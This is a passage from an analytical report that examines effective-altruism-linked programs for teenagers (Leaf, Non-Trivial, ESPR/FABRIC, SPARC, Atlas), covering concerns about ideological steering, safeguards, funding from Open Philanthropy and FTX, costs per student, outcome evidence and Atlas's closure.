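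All of this comes from one staff member's account of a camp held before FABRIC's current management took over. It is good evidence that someone on the staff wanted to recruit and that colleagues objected, but weak evidence about ESPR today. Students can at least see from the current advertisements that AI is on the program.

*The Road You Might Want To Take* makes a subtler criticism, and names Leaf and Non-Trivial as the most prominent examples of programs for teenagers. Arjun, who wrote it, encountered effective altruism while unsure what to do after school. Arjun worries about "passive prescriptivism", in which a teenager without a plan meets a friendly community with a ready-made answer to how to live, and adopts it without much thought, even if nobody pushes them to. Arjun adds that a less prescriptive approach might have been better for their mental health, and that discussions of AI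 safety probably did more harm in this respect than effective altruism in general. Arjun does not claim to have had this experience at Leaf or Non-Trivial, and praises Non-Trivial for explaining its motives and its relationship to effective altruism on its website.

Being open about motives answers the charge of false pretences but not Arjun's worry, because students can know exactly where an idea comes from and still adopt it too quickly. The mentors may make the ideas more attractive. Leaf and Non-Trivial gave staff roles to 42 young adults in 2026, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* describes one who facilitated for both. He was an undergraduate at Warwick, vice-president of the university's effective altruism group and a researcher on how to verify compliance with rules on computing power for AI, though the other 41 may have different backgrounds. A sixteen-year-old may find it easier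 to talk to someone like him than to a teacher, and so be less willing to disagree.

After Leaf's 2022 residential, Harris acknowledged anecdotal evidence that some of the feared risks of working with this age group had materialised, and gave "some evidence of overwhelmingness" as an example. Harris did not report how many students felt overwhelmed or why. The cause could have been distress about catastrophes or simply too much material. A high-school student who commented on Non-Trivial's launch announcement in 2022 had the second problem with the standard introductory courses on effective altruism, finding them overwhelming because of the unfamiliar information and big words. The same student praised Non-Trivial's lessons for "subtly teaching EA principles", which a critic would object to.

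Residential camps probably carry more risk of both kinds, because students spend ten days learning, making friends and talking late into the night with the same small group. A Leaf student spends five hours a week on the course and the rest of the week among family, friends and teachers who may strongly disagree with what it teaches.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Atlas responded by aiming to find instructors who would help participants "achieve and clarify their own values (rather than trying to change them)", and it did not treat changes in career plans as the goal of the program. This policy is reasonable but open to the commenter's objection that everything depends on who is teaching. Atlas published no check on whether instructors followed it.

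Non-Trivial went further in 2024, when it reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, particularly about ideas associated with effective altruism. It then rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of effective altruism, and held events and online discussions about that criticism. It also changed the prize scoring so that it no longer depended on the cause a student had chosen. This may be the most important change, because students who want to win will try to work out what the judges like. It also implies that the earlier rules favoured some causes. The sponsored awards of 2026 bring back a little of the incentive to choose a favoured cause, though not in the main competition.

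Non-Trivial's first goal for 2025 was for participants to engage critically with the question of how to make a difference. It planned to measure this by asking whether they agreed with "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research." This is a sensible question, but students can feel free to choose even when the reading list has already narrowed their options.

In 2026 Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* reported that the feedback forms and anonymous forms from the Research Foundations Program contained no reports of harm "tied to content, ideology, or interpersonal dynamics". This is reassuring about serious, obvious harm. Even if all 417 students who finished had answered candidly, though, zero reports would be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.7%, or one student in 140. A bigger weakness is that more than a fifth of the accepted students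 did not finish, and anyone who left because the material upset them may never have filled in a form. The finding also covers only the four-week program, not the Fellowship, where students spend twice as long and work closely with a mentor.

Feedback forms are a poor way to detect whether a program steers students toward its organisers' opinions, because students who have adopted those opinions will not usually report this as harm. They are more likely to say that the program opened their eyes and to recommend it to their friends.

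Knowing which way students' opinions move would be more informative. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that 82.5% of students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted, so the course does influence them, at least in the short term. Leaf's summary doesn't break the shifts down by problem. If some students moved towards AI safety and others towards global health or climate change, the charge of steering would be weak. If nearly all of them moved towards the organisers' own priorities, the charge would be stronger but still unproven, because good arguments also move people in one direction. It would then matter whether the students had read the best objections. Parents can check this by asking for the reading list before the course starts.

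## What the programs cost, who pays and what the results show

### The grants

Until 2024, most of these programs depended on money from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The table lists the grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures record for each program. An exit grant is a final grant that gives an organisation time to find other funders.

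| Program | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 (March 2022); $1,800,000 (December 2022); $2,000,000 (April 2023) | $8.8 million |
| ESPR and FABRIC | $120,000 (EuroSPARC pilot); $340,000 (May 2017); $510,000; $4,715,000 (2022); $1,436,000; $500,000; $582,000 (exit grant) | $8.2 million |
| Non-Trivial | $1,005,000 (July 2022); $315,894 (May 2023); $1,264,691 (October 2023); $916,374 (exit grant, April 2025) | $3.5 million |
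| SPARC | $700,000 (August 2022); $180,000 (exit grant, August 2024) | $0.9 million, without grants before 2022 |

Atlas received its $8.8 million within 13 months, while ESPR and FABRIC took about eight years to receive nearly as much. More than half of the ESPR and FABRIC total came in 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave ESPR $4,715,000 for its camps and an alumni residency in London. Most of their other grants covered two years each, including Open Philanthropy's $1,436,000 grant, *FABRIC — General Support*, and its separate $500,000 grant for free camps. Leaf is not in the table because its early money came mainly from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects within effective altruism.

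Open Philanthropy's goals for its grants went beyond education. When it funded the EuroSPARC pilot, it noted in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* that CFAR wanted to grow the talent pipeline for work on AI risk. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, Open Philanthropy hoped in 2022 that SPARC would also interest students in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy made its October 2023 grant to Non-Trivial as part of its work to build a community of people who reduce global catastrophic risks.

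EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists another $5 million for Atlas from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Atlas probably never received the full amount. Someone who had read the bankruptcy filings said that about $2.5 million of what FTX paid to the American arm of Effective Ventures was for Atlas.

Atlas's tax returns are consistent with a partial payment. The contributions it reported receiving from 2022 to 2024 exceeded Open Philanthropy's grants by $2.5 million using the 2022 figure in Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, or by $4.4 million using the one in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. Both sums include any gifts from other donors and could miss money that Effective Ventures spent on Atlas's behalf, so they don't establish how much was paid.

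The FTX estate later recovered the money. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022. One commenter said this would not leave Atlas with a shortfall.

### Good Ventures leaves

Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* on 14 June that the foundation would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures said that it had expanded into more fields than its leaders had the time and energy to engage with, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The foundation did not list the sub-causes, but Non-Trivial named high school programs as one of them in *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*.

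Moskovitz gave more personal reasons in the discussion under Open Philanthropy's post. He wrote that every field he funded took his energy and attention as well as his money, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if supporting it did good in expectation. SPARC and ESPR belong to that community more clearly than Non-Trivial does. But Moskovitz was writing about the community in general, so it is unclear how much his reasons had to do with teenagers.

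SPARC and FABRIC received their exit grants in 2024. FABRIC's $582,000 was meant to last about a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC — General Support (2024)*. Non-Trivial had enough money for most of 2025 but reported funding gaps of about $360,000 for that year and $1 million for 2026. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* then provided $916,374 to support it for two more years.

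Non-Trivial's grantmaker at Open Philanthropy estimated that the program met the organisation's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach, and said, "I would like to see them get funded." Non-Trivial published this in an appeal for donations, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering quotation. Even so, the exit should not be read as a judgment that the program had failed.

### Parents and a mathematics foundation

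In 2025 Leaf had only enough left from its last grant to run one summer cohort. It appealed for £70,000 and warned that it might not be able to continue operating. One funder had already turned it down without giving a reason.

Parents now pay a large part of Leaf's costs. They donated £5,600 in early 2024, and Harris expected them to cover 10–40% of the cost of later online programs. For winter 2026, Leaf replaced donations with four levels of tuition, from free to a "Supporter" rate. Leaf reported in *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* that 42% of families chose the free tier, yet revenue doubled to about $45,000. With 368 students enrolled, the families that paid contributed an average of roughly $210 each.

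The summer cohort brought in another $59,000. After the direct costs of both cohorts, Leaf had about $28,000 left, which is not enough to pay a full-time chief executive, so it still needs a donor. Leaf and Non-Trivial have a commitment of several years' support from Carina Initiatives, but their announcement doesn't include the amount.

If a student became a number theorist after attending a camp, a mathematics foundation like Carina would consider that a success, while a funder like Open Philanthropy, which was worried about global catastrophes, would consider it neutral at best. The change of funder might therefore reduce the pressure to produce AI safety researchers, but it might also make the programs favour mathematicians over historians, for example.

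It is too early to see either effect. ESPR was already a camp for mathematically gifted students in 2017, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality*, so FABRIC's search for such students is not evidence of Carina's influence.

### Cost per participant

| Program | Calculation | Approximate cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, winter 2026 | $35,000 ÷ 320 certificates | $110 |
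| Leaf, summer 2026 | $41,000 ÷ 364 certificates | $113 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | $300,000 ÷ 125 completed projects | $2,400 at most |
| FABRIC camps | $582,000 ÷ 90 to 120 students | $4,900–6,500 |
| SPARC, 2022 grant | $700,000 ÷ 60 students over two years | $11,700 |
| Atlas Fellowship, 2022–2024 | $13.4 million ÷ 210 Fellows | $64,000 |

Leaf's costs are its tuition revenue minus the profit it reported on each cohort. They leave out curriculum development, insurance and the salaries of people who work between cohorts. If those expenses came to $90,000 a year, the amount of the 2025 appeal, and Leaf issued 1,000 certificates a year, each certificate would cost about $200. But this calculation doesn't count the 657 people who finished a winter course on their own.

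The figure for Non-Trivial is an upper limit because it counts the whole $300,000 as spending on the Fellows, although 417 students also finished the introductory program. Dividing the $300,000 by those 417 students, who include most or all of the future Fellows, gives about $720 each. Non-Trivial did not say whether the $300,000 includes its $70,000 in grants, scholarships and prizes, or the cost of all its staff.

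In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial estimated that $360,000 would pay for another 100 Fellows, or $3,600 each. Much of the difference may come from scholarships, which the program no longer gives to every Fellow.

The estimates for the camps are the roughest. The FABRIC estimate assumes that the exit grant paid for a full year of three or four camps with 30 students each. The SPARC estimate assumes that the 2022 grant covered two camps of 30 students and that nobody else contributed. SPARC's exit grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support*, would come to only $6,000 per student if it paid for one camp.

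Atlas's costs are easier to check. *Atlas Fellowship*, by the critic who began the scholarship dispute, estimates that the program cost $80,000 to $90,000 per Fellow. It counts $6.74 million in scholarships, smaller awards and project funding for about 100 Fellows, before the cost of instructors, venues and travel.

Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* gives total expenses of $8.1 million for 2022, or about $73,000 for each of the 111 Fellows who attended. Cause IQ lists $3.5 million for the same year, probably because Atlas first recorded scholarships when it paid them and later when it promised them. Adding up all three years avoids most of this problem and gives $64,000 per Fellow, so the critic's estimate was slightly too high.

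The scholarship was only part of Atlas's expenses. In 2023, when the scholarship was much smaller, Atlas spent $4.46 million and hosted 88 students, or about $51,000 per student, according to Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*. Excluding scholarships and grants, the figure was $39,000. Premises cost $1.1 million, and Atlas recovered perhaps a third of that by renting out space.

These figures cover different expenses. Leaf's and Non-Trivial's students work at home, while camps have to pay for housing and food. Atlas gave much of the money it spent to its students.

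Leaf's certificate takes at least 25 hours, so it costs about $4 an hour, or $8 with the overheads assumed above. A FABRIC camp with twelve hours of activity a day costs $40 to $54 an hour. An hour at a camp may well do more for a student than an hour with a problem sheet, but it would have to do at least five times as much to be equally good value.

### Leaf's study of its own camp

The strongest evidence on whether any of these programs works comes from Leaf, and it is discouraging. In 2023 Harris and Michael Noetel studied the Changemakers Fellowship, Leaf's last residential program. Three months after the program, they surveyed the students Leaf had accepted and those it had narrowly rejected, and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups.

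Comparing participants with rejected applicants is much more informative than an ordinary feedback form. Suppose 60% of participants change their career plans within three months, but so do 50% of narrowly rejected applicants, because sixteen-year-olds often change their minds. Only about ten percentage points could then be attributed to the program.

Harris found some evidence of positive changes, but had hoped for more given the program's cost. Its estimated cost-effectiveness fell to about a third of the 2022 residential's.

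Harris published no effect sizes, so readers can't tell a small effect from an uncertain one. The study also wasn't randomised. Leaf had accepted the students it thought more promising, and statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences. Rejected applicants may have joined other programs, which would make Leaf's effect look smaller than it was. Three months is also too short to see whether a student chooses a different degree two years later.

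The fall to a third is weaker evidence than the comparison itself, because it was Harris's guess and Harris had not evaluated the 2022 program as rigorously. The earlier estimate may have been too high, which would account for part of the apparent decline.

ESPR and the Changemakers Fellowship both brought able teenagers of about the same age together for a week or so, and both cost far more than an online course. Leaf's result is a reason to doubt that an intense week reliably changes what such students do, however strongly they feel about it at the time. It does not show that ESPR fails, because FABRIC's team has more experience, its camp is longer, and it teaches different things to students selected in a different way.

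FABRIC could find out by repeating Leaf's study, with the applicants it rejects after an interview as the comparison group.

Leaf responded to the study by replacing the program, which had done poorly in a demanding test, with online courses that had not been tested in the same way. This was slightly odd, though Harris had some reason for it. Students on the 2023 history course reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers Fellows, at a much lower cost. But these were the students' own reports, and the comparison with rejected applicants was meant to provide better evidence than self-reports.

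### Satisfaction and completion

Students like all the programs that have scores. In 2026, they rated their likelihood of recommending Leaf at 8.6 out of 10 for the winter cohort and 8.7 for the summer cohort. Non-Trivial received 8.8 for its introductory program and 9.2 for the Fellowship, up from 8.5 in 2023 and 9.0 in 2024.

Such scores probably can't distinguish a good program from an excellent one. In early 2024 Harris put far less effort into Leaf's AI curriculum than into the other courses, and the average rating across the courses was still 9.0. Harris concluded that Leaf could add courses quickly. It is equally possible that students were rating the discussions and the company, or that able teenagers give generous ratings to people who take them seriously.

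Completion rates are harder to inflate, because students have to do the work. Leaf's rose from 68% to 87% in winter 2026, and the share of students who handed in a few activities and then gave up fell from 25% to 8%. Leaf thought "something structural" had changed and credited clearer communication with students. In the summer the rate fell to 76%, so part of the winter result was probably luck or an unusually committed group.

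The completion rate for Non-Trivial's introductory program rose seven percentage points to 78% in 2026. The rate for Fellows was 91%, which is unsurprising because they were chosen for their work in the introductory program.

Leaf also asks students how much their career plans have changed. The winter average was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 4.7. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of this the course caused.

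### What alumni go on to do

Non-Trivial surveyed 454 former participants for its 2024 review, and 164 of them, or 36%, replied. The most striking achievements they mentioned were a report for the UN and a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. People with good news are more likely to answer such a survey.

Non-Trivial also said that about 57% of its Fellows end up at an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten. This figure is based on the 85 Fellows who reported a university place, out of nearly 300 graduates. Many of the others were probably still at school.

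The larger problem is that these students were likely to succeed anyway. If a program selected teenagers with SAT scores as high as those of Harvard students and only sent them a letter of congratulation, many of them would still be at famous universities a few years later, and some would have published research or won medals. The program could truthfully list all of this as alumni success, even though it had done almost nothing to cause it.

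Non-Trivial's own data show how much selection matters. Among the 2024 participants who reported a university place, 43% of the 37 Fellows were going to one of these top universities, compared with 20% of the 20 Finalists, who took only the introductory program. Eight weeks of project work is unlikely to have more than doubled a student's chances. Non-Trivial had chosen the stronger students as Fellows, and chance may have widened the gap because the groups were small.

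By 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial had followed the careers of more than 500 recent alumni. At least 40 of them had a role in a university group or at an effective altruism or AI safety organisation. That is up to 8% of those tracked. The share among all alumni may be lower, since alumni with such roles are easier to find.

These 40 are better evidence of influence than the university places. Ability alone can explain why someone goes to Oxford, but few able people end up at an AI safety organisation. Leaf and Non-Trivial also referred alumni to these and other organisations more than 1,500 times in 2026, so they could plausibly have helped.

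Some of the 40 would no doubt have ended up there anyway, since a program that mentions large global problems attracts teenagers who already care about them. A donor who had met Non-Trivial alumni through work at 80,000 Hours thought that, for many, the program had been either their first contact with effective altruism or their first real chance to act on it. This bears on what the alumni would have done without the program, though it is a supporter's opinion.

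Adding up the successes of different programs would also count people twice if they attended more than one, as some Changemakers Fellows did.

### Why Atlas closed

Vollmer listed money first among three reasons for closing the Atlas Fellowship in a letter on its website. Vollmer had hoped to teach hundreds of students a year and no longer expected funders to pay for it. FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and Open Philanthropy's latest grant was less than half the size of its first. Good Ventures announced its withdrawal seven months after Atlas closed, so that announcement can't have been the cause.

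Atlas could not have continued for long without new donations. At the end of 2023 it had $2.9 million in cash but owed $3.1 million in grants, presumably mostly scholarships it had promised. Its net assets of $0.8 million would have covered about two months of spending at that year's rate.

Vollmer wrote in the letter that Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He mentioned a thorough evaluation but gave no figures from it, so readers cannot tell whether the program achieved little or just less than its founders' very high hopes.

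The third reason, the staff's wish to work on AI safety, is not evidence that Atlas had failed, because people can leave a successful program for work they consider more urgent. Vollmer's admission about the results is stronger evidence, because few people had a stronger motive to believe the program worked.
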